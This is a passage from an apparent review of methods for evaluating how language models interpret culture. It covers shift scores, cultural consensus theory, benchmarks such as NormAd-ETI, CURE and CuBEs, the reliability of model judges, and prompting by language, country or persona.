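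The shift score is not enough by itself either. Imagine a third model that predicts group A perfectly and gives (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) for group B. Its score is exactly 1, although it predicts that joy is rarer in B than in A, when it is three times as common. Its overestimate of calm cancels out its error on joy. Subtracting one prediction from the other also removes any error that is the same for both groups. A benchmark would therefore need to report a distance alongside the shift.

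### Shifts that are too small, and some that are too large

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a similar score. It compares four models' estimates with survey answers from 25,422 people in 90 societies. The people rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, such as arguing at a party, from −2.5 to +2.5. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, estimated the average rating in each society.

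The models made societies look too similar, with estimates that varied across societies only 43% to 49% as much as the human ratings. They also often misjudged which societies were stricter. Across societies, the average correlation between estimates and survey ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. Within a society, the correlation across scenarios was at least 0.83, so the estimates reflected that some things are less acceptable than others nearly everywhere. The models estimated differences between societies much more accurately for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper.

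For 16 of the societies, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the slope relating a model's deviations from the average society to the human deviations. With two groups, this slope is the shift score above. With English prompts, the slopes ranged from 0.28 to 0.45. With prompts in local languages, the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates doubled from 41% to 82% of the human spread, but its slope rose only from 0.33 to 0.45. Much of the extra variation did not follow the human differences, which comparing the spreads alone would not have shown.

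In this test, the model estimates a group's average rating, so the task resembles the question about how most viewers in Japan would react to the lanterns. The test does not show how the model itself would read a scene, or whether it knows how much people in a society disagree. The respondents were also mostly students, although Eriksson and colleagues found that students' average ratings were almost identical to those of the full sample.

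Models can also exaggerate differences between cultures. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared the gap in emotionality that models attribute to women and men with the gap in personality data from 48 countries. The human gap ranged from 0.41 standard deviations in Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. Across 24 combinations of model and language, the models' gaps ranged from 0.06 to 2.04, about two and a half times the human range. The largest came from Claude in Korean, the language of the country with the smallest human gap. The smallest came from a different model in English, so the range mixes differences between models with differences between languages and is not a shift score for any one model.

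### When a group has one answer

Keeping every distribution would also be a mistake if a group shares an answer that some of its members don't know. Cultural consensus theory is a method for deciding when this is the case. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) developed it for anthropologists who interview people without knowing the right answers. *Culture as Consensus* cites Ward Goodenough's view of culture as knowledge that people learn, which Geertz opposed.

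The theory assumes that there is one correct answer to each question for everyone in the group, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Person *i* knows any given answer with probability *D_i*, called their competence, and otherwise guesses among *L* options. Two people will therefore give the same answer with probability

*M_ij* = *D_i* *D_j* + (1 − *D_i* *D_j*)/*L*.

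Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the product of their competences from how often they agree:

*D_i* *D_j* = (*L* *M_ij* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

In one of Romney and colleagues' examples, two students gave the same answer to 34 of 40 true-or-false questions, or 85%, so the product of their competences is (2 × 0.85 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.70. One product is not enough to determine two competences, but a group of four has six pairs, which give six products for estimating four competences. The researcher puts the products for all pairs in an agreement matrix and uses factor analysis to find the competences that best reproduce it. For these two students, the estimates were 0.90 and 0.76, whose product is 0.68.

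The researcher then works out the consensus answer by giving more weight to the answers of more competent people. Suppose someone with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and someone with a competence of 0.2 says "false". Counting lucky guesses, they are right 90% and 60% of the time. The probability that "true" is correct is then 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, whereas a simple vote would be tied.

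Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students whose answers they could check. They estimated each student's competence from agreement alone, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, corrected for guessing. The method recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It missed the question about the star of the film *Spartacus* because most of the students gave the same wrong name.

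The agreement matrix also shows whether the assumptions fit. If there is only one set of answers, the first factor should be several times larger than the second, and everyone's loading on it (how closely their answers follow it) should be positive. Romney and colleagues looked at how people in a Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. The first factor accounted for 69% of the variation in answers about whether each disease was contagious, and the second for 8%. For answers about whether each disease needed a hot or a cold medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative loadings. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople shared a set of beliefs about contagion but not about hot and cold medicines.

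A benchmark designer could use the same check before reducing a group's answers to one label. If the answers failed the check, the majority label would misrepresent the group. A pass would be less conclusive for readings than for facts, because the theory treats anyone who departs from the consensus as less competent. In group A, that would include the three people in ten who see calm or joy in the scene. Romney and colleagues wrote that preferences would need a different kind of model.

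### Sixty rows for a country

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to language models. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries, five with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and five with a lot, such as Peru. They asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, using six prompts per model, and treated the 60 sets of answers as 60 respondents. They then compared people and models on their consensus answers and on the share of variation that the first factor explained.

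On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 88% of questions in the less diverse countries and 80% in the more diverse ones. But the first factor explained more of the variation for models than for people, by 12 percentage points in the less diverse countries and 23 in the more diverse ones. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. On happiness, the answers matched on only 36% and 44% of questions, respectively. In the less diverse countries, the first factor explained 31 points less of the variation for models than for people, so the models lacked a consensus that people had. In the more diverse countries, it explained only 3 points less.

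The 60 rows probably cannot stand for a population. One model's answers to six prompts are not as independent as six people's answers, particularly at a temperature of 0, which removes almost all randomness. Five of the ten models also belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If related models share a mistake, the method will count it as a consensus, as it did with the students and *Spartacus*.

A more basic difficulty is that most of the prompts ask how "someone" from a country would answer, which invites an estimate of the typical answer. If 60 well-informed experts were asked how someone in group A would read the lanterns, they might all say "mourning", even if only 70% of the group read them that way. Their agreement would look like inflated consensus, but they would not be wrong. Pothugunta and Lalor could have distinguished inflated consensus from correct estimates of the typical answer by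 asking the models what share of people would give each answer. However, there is other evidence that models vary too little, including Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results on emotional expression.

The five questions listed under happiness ask how often a person or their family has gone without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. These questions measure hardship, so the lack of consensus is weak evidence of how models interpret happiness. The smallest models also fitted the human pattern worst, especially on these questions, and may have had trouble with the task.

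The statistics are also crude with so few questions. Pothugunta and Lalor measured agreement by correlating people's answers, but a correlation can't be calculated for someone who answers "never" to all five questions. With only five questions, the first factor must explain at least a quarter of the variation even if everyone answers at random. They also used the absolute value of each loading, so a respondent who consistently opposes the consensus can look as competent as one who follows it. Romney and colleagues treated a mix of positive and negative loadings as evidence that the theory did not apply.

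### Regions that disagree with themselves

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found comments from social media. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each of about 4,500 comments. One comment challenged Trump supporters to defend a "child predator Christian". Most raters in Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa found it offensive, but most in North America and Western Europe did not.

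A benchmark's answer key would therefore depend on which region's majority labels it used. But people within each region also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, while agreement between people in a region and those elsewhere ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. In the region that included China, people agreed with each other no more than with people elsewhere.

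With three raters per region, many regional labels will differ by chance. If 60% of people in every region found a comment offensive, at least two of the eight regional majority labels would differ about 97% of the time. Davani and colleagues also chose comments likely to divide people, all of them in English. Their examples show that a label can differ between regions, but not how often this reflects a real regional difference.

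They also grouped the raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Raters in one of the six moral groups agreed with each other more closely than raters in any region did, at 0.18, but two of the groups agreed no more than the least cohesive region. Moral values may sometimes identify people with similar readings better than region does, but not reliably enough to replace it.

A model may match one group's labels more often than another's for reasons that have little to do with culture. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, combined five offensive-language datasets containing 219,359 labels in total. They compared how closely GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with women and men, and with annotators of different ethnicities. In every dataset that included both Black and White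 annotators, the models' answers correlated more closely with those of the White annotators. Other differences between groups appeared in some datasets and reversed in others.

Alipour and colleagues then used a regression to predict whether a model would agree with an annotator's label. With only the annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset as predictors, the pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much the predictors explain, was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added how much people disagreed about the text, how readily the annotator found things offensive, how closely the annotator matched others of the same gender or ethnicity, and the label itself.

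Some of this increase is simple arithmetic. If nearly everyone gives a text the same label, a model that matches one annotator will match most of them. The additions also did not account for the difference between Black and White annotators, which became slightly larger. But the study shows a real risk for cultural comparisons. If Swahili annotators disagree more than English ones, a model will match individual Swahili annotators less often even if it understands both groups equally well. If each group labels different texts, the difficulty of the texts may also explain the gap. D3CODE avoids this second problem because people from every region rated every comment.

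### A "neutral" label with no disagreement behind it

Benchmarks use an answer such as "neutral" for different purposes, not always to allow for disagreement. NormAd-ETI has 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model has to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" to whether someone's behaviour is acceptable. It receives one of three kinds of context: a specific rule of behaviour, a country with a general value, or only the name of a country.

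In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark. They point out that the benchmark's designers label a story Neutral when they have paired it with an unrelated rule from another culture. In one example, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about dressing neatly. The label means that the rule does not apply, not that people are divided about the behaviour.

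When a prompt gives only the name of a country, a model cannot determine that the rule is irrelevant, because the rule is missing. In this example, the prompt names Peru, although the story came from Austria. On average, seven models answered 47% of Neutral items correctly with the rule, 14% with the country and a general value, and 5% with the country alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 84% to zero. The country alone doesn't provide enough information to infer the designers' label, so a low score in that condition does not show that a model lacks knowledge of Peruvian manners.

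Singh and colleagues therefore asked separately whether the rule applied and whether the behaviour was acceptable. They scored both with Youden's J, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect answers. When the models were given only the country instead of the rule, their average score for whether the rule applied fell from 0.63 to 0.05. Their score for whether the behaviour was acceptable fell from 0.88 to 0.53, which is still much better than chance. Adding a definition of "Neither" to the original question raised the share of correct Neutral answers by 33 percentage points when the models were given the rule and 36 when they were given the country and a general value, but only 12 when they were given the country alone.

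Even with the questions separated and the rule visible, the five small models were on average 38 points more likely to say wrongly that the rule did not apply when the behaviour was unacceptable than when it was acceptable. The two stronger models showed no such gap. The benchmark has no human scores for the version with only a country name, so nobody knows how well people from that country would do on it.

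### How close a perfect model could get

A human ceiling is the best score that the human data allow. The obvious measure, how often one person agrees with the rest of their group, can be too low because a person's answer reflects their own experience and mood, which a good estimate of the group's average leaves out. A model can therefore beat it without being superhuman. Alipour and colleagues compared each annotator's labels with the average of everyone else's. In three of the five datasets, the models correlated more closely with the group than individual annotators typically did.

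The number of people sampled also limits how well a model can score. Suppose a model gave the true distributions for groups A and B in the worked example. If the answer key came from five people per group, the model's average Manhattan distance from the key would be about 0.44, close to Model 2's distance of 0.50 from the true distributions. With 100 people per group, the average would fall to about 0.10.

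Small panels also make human shifts look larger than they are, because chance differences between panels add to the real ones. This inflates the sum of squares in the shift score's denominator, so a perfect model appears to shift too little. The next table shows a perfect model's approximate score on a large set of items if the designer pools the results before dividing. The first column of scores assumes shifts as large as in the worked example, and the second assumes shifts half that size with similar disagreement within the groups.

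| People per group | Shift as in the example | Shift half that size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A model that makes no mistakes could score 0.41 on a benchmark with five annotators per group. Fifty people per group would be enough to detect large shifts, but smaller shifts would need 100 or more.

A designer can correct for part of the noise from small samples by splitting each group's respondents into two halves and keeping only the differences between groups that appear in both. Eriksson and colleagues had a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society. From the two halves, they estimated that a perfect model's ratings would correlate with the survey ratings at about 0.90, far above the models' 0.23 to 0.33. After they corrected the human spread between societies for noise, the models' spread was still only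 47% to 54% as large, slightly higher than before the correction, so small samples cannot explain why the models made societies look so similar.

The shift score does not work when two groups read an item the same way, because the human shift is then close to zero. Such items are still useful, since a model that changes its answer where people do not may be relying on a stereotype. A test would need to include some of them and report the model's shift on them separately. This check is not possible with CEDAR, because Dai and colleagues removed the scenes that their three models labelled the same way in every language.

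## Judging open-ended interpretations

A label distribution records only the readings on the list of labels. A viewer who thinks the white lanterns look like a funeral staged for tourists can't express that with CEDAR's 14 emotions. A model that writes its own reading isn't limited to a list, but someone then has to judge whether the reading is good.

### What people saw in images of their own cultures

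Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, studied how people make such judgements without a fixed scale. They recruited 37 people: 11 from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India. Each wrote prompts combining an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and participants commented on their own images alone before joining a four-hour workshop. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined.

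Automatic scores can already detect when a real object looks wrong, which was one of the faults the participants found. Sri Lanka has only one Lotus Tower, and the image generator could not draw it accurately. The other faults were harder to check against a photograph. A Sri Lankan participant noticed that beaches never appeared, although the country is an island. An Indian participant thought the saris looked northern and "mainstream". One picture of the Sinhalese new year showed Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns, and another showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, where nobody would do that.

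All the men in the images of Pakistan had beards. Many Pakistani men do, so checking any single picture would reveal nothing wrong. The participants objected to the whole set because it repeated a Western stereotype.

Participants also disagreed about what the images should show. One Pakistani participant wanted to keep the stray cats and electricity poles, but said that ambassadors would want them removed. Another defended pictures of women in traditional dress as true to the culture, while a third thought one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A participant from Kashmir pointed out that women in hijabs might add diversity elsewhere but are the majority where she lives. A fixed diversity score that rewarded hijabs would therefore have rewarded images of the majority in her region.

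Qadri and colleagues recommend keeping fixed scores for facts such as the shape of a tower. For other judgments, they want researchers to develop the measures with the communities depicted and to let the judges talk to each other, because discussion changes what people notice. But judges who have talked no longer give independent opinions, and one confident speaker can sway the others. The individual comments could have shown how far opinions moved, but the paper reports themes and quotations and does not count how often each fault came up. Thirty of the 37 participants were under 35, and Qadri and colleagues do not claim that other groups would name the same faults.

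### Scoring explanations against a written norm

In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) turn these ideas into a benchmark for text and distinguish three conditions. In a thin test, the model answers a question about a norm with no context, as in a survey. In a thin-with-context test, it reads about a person and a situation and judges only whether some behaviour is acceptable. In a thick test, it also explains its answer in two to four sentences. Vo and Koyejo ran the second and third conditions on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, with 1,000 items from each of four datasets. GPT-5 scored the explanations, using a different measure for each dataset.

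| Dataset | Measure | What the explanation has to do | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Coverage | State every essential part of the written rule | 0.40–0.55 |
| SpecNorm | Specificity | Give the norm of the subgroup, not only the broader one | 0.39–0.58 |
| CASA | Connotation | Explain what a symbol means and apply it to the situation | 0.54–0.79 |
| CultureBank | Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

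Vo and Koyejo's results only partly support their conclusion that tests without explanations systematically overestimate cultural competence. Models usually got a higher share of yes-or-no answers right when they did not have to explain themselves. But when every type of answer counted equally, the average score was 0.74 with explanations and 0.67 without, so models did better on the rarer answers when they explained themselves.

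It is also unclear how much the thick condition changes the ranking of models, because the paper gives no correlation between the two rankings. The top model does vary by measure, with Claude Sonnet 4 first on coverage and Qwen3-235B first on coherence. Vo and Koyejo take this as a sign that the four measures capture independent skills. However, Qwen3-235B was also among the top three on connotation, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 came last on both connotation and coherence. Each measure has its own dataset, so different questions could equally explain why results differ between measures.

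The irrelevant rules that Singh and colleagues found attached to NormAd's Neutral stories also make the coverage scores less reliable. CURE's prompt gives the model only the country and the story and offers "neutral" as an answer, so the test seems to include these stories. Some of the low coverage is therefore probably due to flaws in the benchmark.

CURE takes most of its terms from Qadri and colleagues but changes what they measure. Connotation in the workshops was whatever an image evoked in the people it showed, whereas in CURE it is whether an explanation fits a description of the symbol written in advance. The model writes freely but loses marks for a sensible reading that departs from the answer key. This makes CURE a better test of whether models can explain a norm than of whether they can interpret a scene.

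### Madam Bæk arrives in heaven

Hershcovich and colleagues propose a way to grade interpretations without an answer key. Their example comes from "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation, but then describes ordinary streets with none of the biblical gold and precious stones. The task is to explain what the comparison adds to the portrait of Madam Bæk.

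One reading connects the heavenly city to her failing health and approaching death. Another finds gentle comedy in the idea of her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Scholars could defend either, or both at once. Hershcovich and colleagues would therefore ask them for three separate judgements:

- whether the answer contains errors, such as an invented quotation;
- how well it connects accurate evidence to its reading, and how it treats the alternatives;
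- how plausible the scholar finds the reading.

An answer that quotes a line Blixen never wrote fails on the first count, whatever it concludes. A second answer might say only that the passage is about death because the new Jerusalem is heaven. It contains no error, but it doesn't explain the missing gold. A third might link the image to Madam Bæk's health and journey, and argue that the plain streets show how calmly she accepts her death. A scholar who prefers the comic reading could rate this answer high for support and only moderate for plausibility, but it would count as wrong on a multiple-choice question with "comedy" as the key.

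When two readings exclude each other, each scholar would divide 100% between them. The two readings of Madam Bæk can coexist, so each scholar would grade them separately. Hershcovich and colleagues would keep every scholar's marks and reasons instead of averaging the marks, because a common reading can be badly argued and a rare one well argued. A label distribution would show only how common each reading was.

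They would also question the model further. They might ask it to trace an allusion, compare two readings, or say what would change if a piece of its evidence were wrong. A model that always gives way to criticism should not score well, because it is sometimes better to hold firm. Less familiar works would make better material than classics, because a model may simply repeat published commentary on a famous story.

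Hershcovich and colleagues present no data for this proposal and say that the method's reliability needs testing. One way to test it would be to give the same answers to scholars who favour opposite readings. If the method works, their marks for support should agree much more closely than their marks for plausibility. If scholars instead mark down the support for any reading they dislike, they are not judging support separately from plausibility.

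The method would also suit some kinds of reading better than others. An interpretation of Blixen needs evidence from the text, but a viewer who finds the lanterns calming doesn't have to argue for it. A model might also argue well for a reading that no Danish reader has ever had. Its marks for support would reflect only the quality of the argument, so someone would still have to ask Danish readers how they understand the passage.

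### Why readers preferred the models' morals

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked both readers and language models for the morals of novels. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country with its own language, and used machine translation to produce every summary in all 14 languages. Three people in each language group read each summary and wrote its moral in a sentence, which gave 588 morals, each from a different person. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models wrote morals for the same summaries and were told to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned.

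The morals drawn from the summary of a Dutch detective novel show the difference in style. A Czech reader concluded that even an old hand can make a mistake, and a Korean reader concluded that not knowing is sometimes a remedy. GPT-4o mostly wrote about justice, a word that appears in 12 of its 14 morals for this novel.

For five of the stories, new readers then chose between pairs of morals in their own language. Across about 2,100 choices, they strongly favoured morals written for the given story and slightly favoured those from their own culture. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to people's in every type of comparison, even when the human morals came from their own culture. Bad grammar is unlikely to explain this preference, since GPT-4o had corrected the grammar of the human morals and all the morals went through the same translation steps.

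To compare values, Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label each moral with any of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. It found security in 45% of its own morals, 24% of Gemini's and 17% of people's. It found none of the ten values in 36% of people's morals and under 3% of the models'. Pleasure and power were rare in people's morals and rarer in the models'. When Gemini did the labelling, it found far more values in all three sets of morals, but these differences were in the same direction. A claimed difference in achievement did not hold up, because Gemini found it slightly more often in the models' morals than in people's. GPT-4o's morals also tend to be longer, which gives them more room to mention a value.

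How well a set of morals represents readers depends on the whole set, but readers in the survey judged one pair at a time and never saw the whole set. Readers judging this way can prefer a set that represents them badly. Suppose 40% of readers would draw lesson X from a story, 30% lesson Y and 30% lesson Z, and a model always writes X. Each reader compares the model's moral with one from a randomly chosen person and picks the one that matches their own view. In 24% of cases only the model's moral matches, and in 18% only the person's does. If readers choose at random the rest of the time, the model wins 53% of the comparisons, although it never gives the lessons that the other 60% would draw. Fluent phrasing would widen the margin.

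The similarity scores fit this explanation. Wu and Piper measured the similarity between embeddings of the morals, where a score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.43 between morals from two people who read a story in the same language, and 0.47 between morals from GPT-4o and a person. An answer near the middle of a group is usually closer to each of the other answers than those answers are to each other.

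Morals written in different languages had an average similarity of about 0.42 for people, 0.57 for Gemini and 0.68 for GPT-4o. Wu and Piper describe the models' higher similarity as cultural flattening. But people's morals were only about 0.01 more similar within a language than between languages, so two Koreans differed almost as much as a Korean and a Swede. Most of the variety missing from GPT-4o's morals must therefore be variety between individuals. Comparing a model's variation within a language with its variation between languages would have required several morals per story in each language, but each model wrote only one.

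Data cleaning could also explain some of the difference. The researchers replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's work. Removing those makes the remaining human morals less similar to the models'. The main similarity results kept the same direction when the researchers put the discarded morals back.

### Judges that ignore culture

Written answers take a long time to read, so researchers often have a second model mark them. The marks are useful only if they match those the relevant people would give.

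*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared model judges with 60 human annotators, five in each of 12 countries. The annotators read short conversations and decided whether an AI system had shown an undesirable behaviour, such as political bias or implicit stereotyping. In a Filipino example, the AI rejects a folk explanation for an illness but helps the user keep a log that mentions it. The annotators had to decide whether this help validates the belief.

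The conversations covered 11 underlying questions of this kind. Only one question got the same majority answer in all 12 countries, and four got opposite answers in different countries. For instance, annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotyping than those elsewhere. The four model judges' answers varied less from country to country than the annotators' did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on a single typical view and understate real cultural differences.

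That explanation may be right, but the design allows others. Each country had its own localized conversations, 372 in all, so some of the differences could come from the conversations rather than the people. Panels of five also exaggerate the differences that the judges are said to have flattened. People within a country often disagreed too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among annotators was 0.54 in Nigeria but only 0.10 in France. The judges did best in the countries where people agreed most.

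Agreement also depends heavily on the type of question. The next table measures it with kappa, where 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The case in which a judge checks an answer against a documented norm comes from *The Culture Within* (2026).

| What the judge decides | Agreement with people (kappa) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the language of an Igbo answer is good | 0.83 | *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* |
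| Whether an answer fits a documented norm | 0.72–0.73 | *The Culture Within* |
| Whether a conversation shows a bad behaviour | 0.63 | Ayad and colleagues |
| Whether an Igbo answer is culturally accurate | 0.11 | *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* |

The studies differ in too many ways for the exact order to mean much, but the two Igbo rows can be compared because they involve the same judge and answers. On cultural accuracy, the judge and the linguist gave identical marks 60% of the time, which is low given that the linguist gave almost every answer zero. The linguist's average was 0.05 and the judge's was 0.57.

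This kind of generosity can look like a preference for one culture. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five mainland Chinese annotators to rate 626 images on a five-point scale. Some images showed things the two groups value differently, such as convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with poor quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Annotators within each group agreed well, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. The ratings of six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, differed from the Americans' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03.

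The models hardly ever gave a 1 or a 2. The Chinese annotators gave higher marks than the other group on most of the disputed images, so a judge that rarely gives low marks would appear to agree with them. Lee and colleagues accept that with a different choice of images, the models could appear closer to the other group. They recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, since a single average over all ten annotators would have hidden the difference.

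*JuICE* (2026) tests whether model judges can find the faults that Qadri and colleagues described, this time in stories, ideas and advice written by models. In one story set in Indonesia, jasmine is a pleasant city smell, but to an Indonesian reader it suggests funerals. Forty-four native speakers from four countries marked errors in 1,050 texts. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and fewer than half of the passages it flagged contained one. Faults of connotation, coherence and the like made up 47% of the errors that people found, but only 24% of those that GPT-5.1 found. Judges did better when the prompt explained the categories and gave examples. The benchmark keeps only errors that every human checker confirmed, so it cannot be used to measure how judges handle faults that local readers disagree about.

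*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a panel of several models would cancel out such weaknesses. Five models and three people marked the same answers to cultural questions. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on the quality of the answers, but only 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales. The models agreed with each other more than with the people, so their consensus was a poor guide to the human view.

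Model judges may also match human ratings in one community but not in another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had members of five African communities rate AI-generated stories about their own cultures. For the Luo, all five model judges' scores correlated with the community's at 0.82 or higher. For the AmaXhosa, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Raters agreed among themselves about equally well in both communities, so human disagreement can't easily explain this difference, though it may explain part of the CuBEs result.

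### Cost, repeatability and expertise

CuBEs is unusual in reporting its annotation costs. The final round of human annotation cost $3,022.50 for 1,860 labels, or about $1.63 each. At that rate, having one person judge each of CURE's 40,000 explanations would cost about $65,000, and having three people judge each would cost nearly $200,000. The workshops in South Asia took 148 hours of participants' time and produced a list of faults with the arguments behind it, but no score that a developer could recompute for a new model.

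Model judges are far cheaper and can mark every new model in the same way. But *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that, while individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves, agreement between judges was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity. A developer who switches to a newer judge may therefore see scores change even though the models under test have not. Keeping the old judge avoids this but preserves its mistakes.

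The usual compromise is to let a model mark everything and have people check a sample. In CURE, three annotators checked 400 explanations, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81. This is encouraging for average scores, but the sample had only ten explanations per model on each dataset. That is too few to show whether GPT-5 favours particular models, and OpenAI also made two of the models it marked. A sample for cultural comparisons would need enough answers from each group to reveal a failure like the one with the AmaXhosa.

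It also matters who judges the interpretations. CURE describes its annotators as trained but doesn't say where they come from, although its items cover 145 countries. That may not matter much for comparing an explanation with a written norm, which a careful reader from anywhere could do. But deciding whether a scene feels wrong takes someone who knows the place, and such people can't always explain their judgement. Several workshop participants could only say that an image had "a vibe", which would be hard to write into instructions for a human or model judge.

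Hershcovich and colleagues want the judges to be literary scholars who know the work, its language and its period. Such scholars are probably the best judges of whether a reading of Blixen is well supported, but they are a poor sample of Danish readers. Hershcovich and colleagues also acknowledge that the conventions of literary scholarship can exclude other voices. Testing how ordinary readers interpret the story would require asking more than five of them.

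Local people have gaps in their knowledge too. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant from the north said people in Skardu celebrate the festival of Nauroz for ten days, with contests in which the person whose egg breaks loses. Another participant had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If researchers recruited a benchmark's judges by country, either participant would qualify to judge a picture of Nauroz.

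## Getting a model to answer from a given cultural standpoint

A human reader interprets every scene from a cultural standpoint, but a language model has learned from text by people in many places, so the tester has to specify whose interpretation it should give. The tester can write the prompt in a particular language, name a country, ask the model to answer as a member of a group, or include hints about cultural background in a conversation. These methods rest on different assumptions and often produce different answers.

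### What each kind of cue assumes

The reason to prompt a model in a culture's main language, according to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), is that texts in that language contain knowledge that is rarer in other languages, and the prompt brings it out. This reasoning assumes that a language identifies one culture, which is doubtful for Spanish or Arabic. It also assumes that the model handles all the languages about equally well, but on CEDAR, Gemma did worse with Japanese instructions even when the scene was in English.

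Naming a country lets the rest of the prompt stay in English. This assumes that the model links the country's name to what its people think, and not only to what outsiders write about them. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that naming China or the United States brought models' survey answers 18.7% closer to that country's when the prompt was in English, but only 4.9% closer when it was in Chinese. The country's name and the prompt's language can also interact. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts that named the user's country in English with prompts that named it in the local language. The local language made Claude's answers less individualist and seems to have had the opposite effect on Gemini's, while GPT-5.4's answers did not change significantly.

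Researchers who use a persona prompt ask the model to answer as a member of a named group, and they assume that it can imitate such people and not just describe them. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, put 600 questions from an English-language forum about personal relationships to eight models, including GPT-5.5. The models answered in ordinary English, in English as a native speaker of another language such as Korean, and in that other language, with the question translated to match. They also chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in ordinary English, 32.3% with the persona and 28.8% in the other language. The persona therefore reduced confrontation by only about a third as much as the change of language did. Won and Hu did not ask any Koreans, so their study does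 not show which set of answers is closer to what Koreans would say.

Personas that differ more are not always more accurate. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) asked models which symptoms of depression Eastern and Western personas would report. The two personas' answers barely differed in English and differed more in local languages, but for Llama the larger difference did not bring the answers closer to what clinicians observe. Other evidence favours cultural prompts. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), removing the country's name and a statement of its norms from the prompt increased the distance between models' answers and Brazilians' answers by about 31%. Some of that benefit may come from telling the model the norms.

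Conversational cues are the most realistic method, but using them assumes that different cues are interchangeable. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled an American user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an outright statement, and measured how each cue changed the models' medical, salary and legal advice. When different kinds of cue signalled the same race, the changes had an average correlation of 0.66. When the same kind of cue signalled Black and White users, the correlation was 0.98. The high correlation between races is not a fault, since race should not affect the right answer to these questions. But the lower correlation between cues means that testers who use names and testers who use dialect are partly measuring different things. Cultural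 cues may behave similarly. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* found that Gemini 3.1's answers changed less for Brazil than for any other country tested when the user stated the country, but more than for any other when the conversation only implied it.

### Chinese readers of American memes

People also find it hard to read from another culture's standpoint. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMEBRIDGE*, asked 100 Americans to contribute ten memes each, with an explanation and a guess at how someone from another culture might misunderstand it. Other Americans labelled the memes' sentiment and emotion, and 621 memes passed the researchers' checks. For each meme, two Chinese participants then chose among the contributor's explanation, the imagined misunderstanding and a wrong explanation written by GPT-4.

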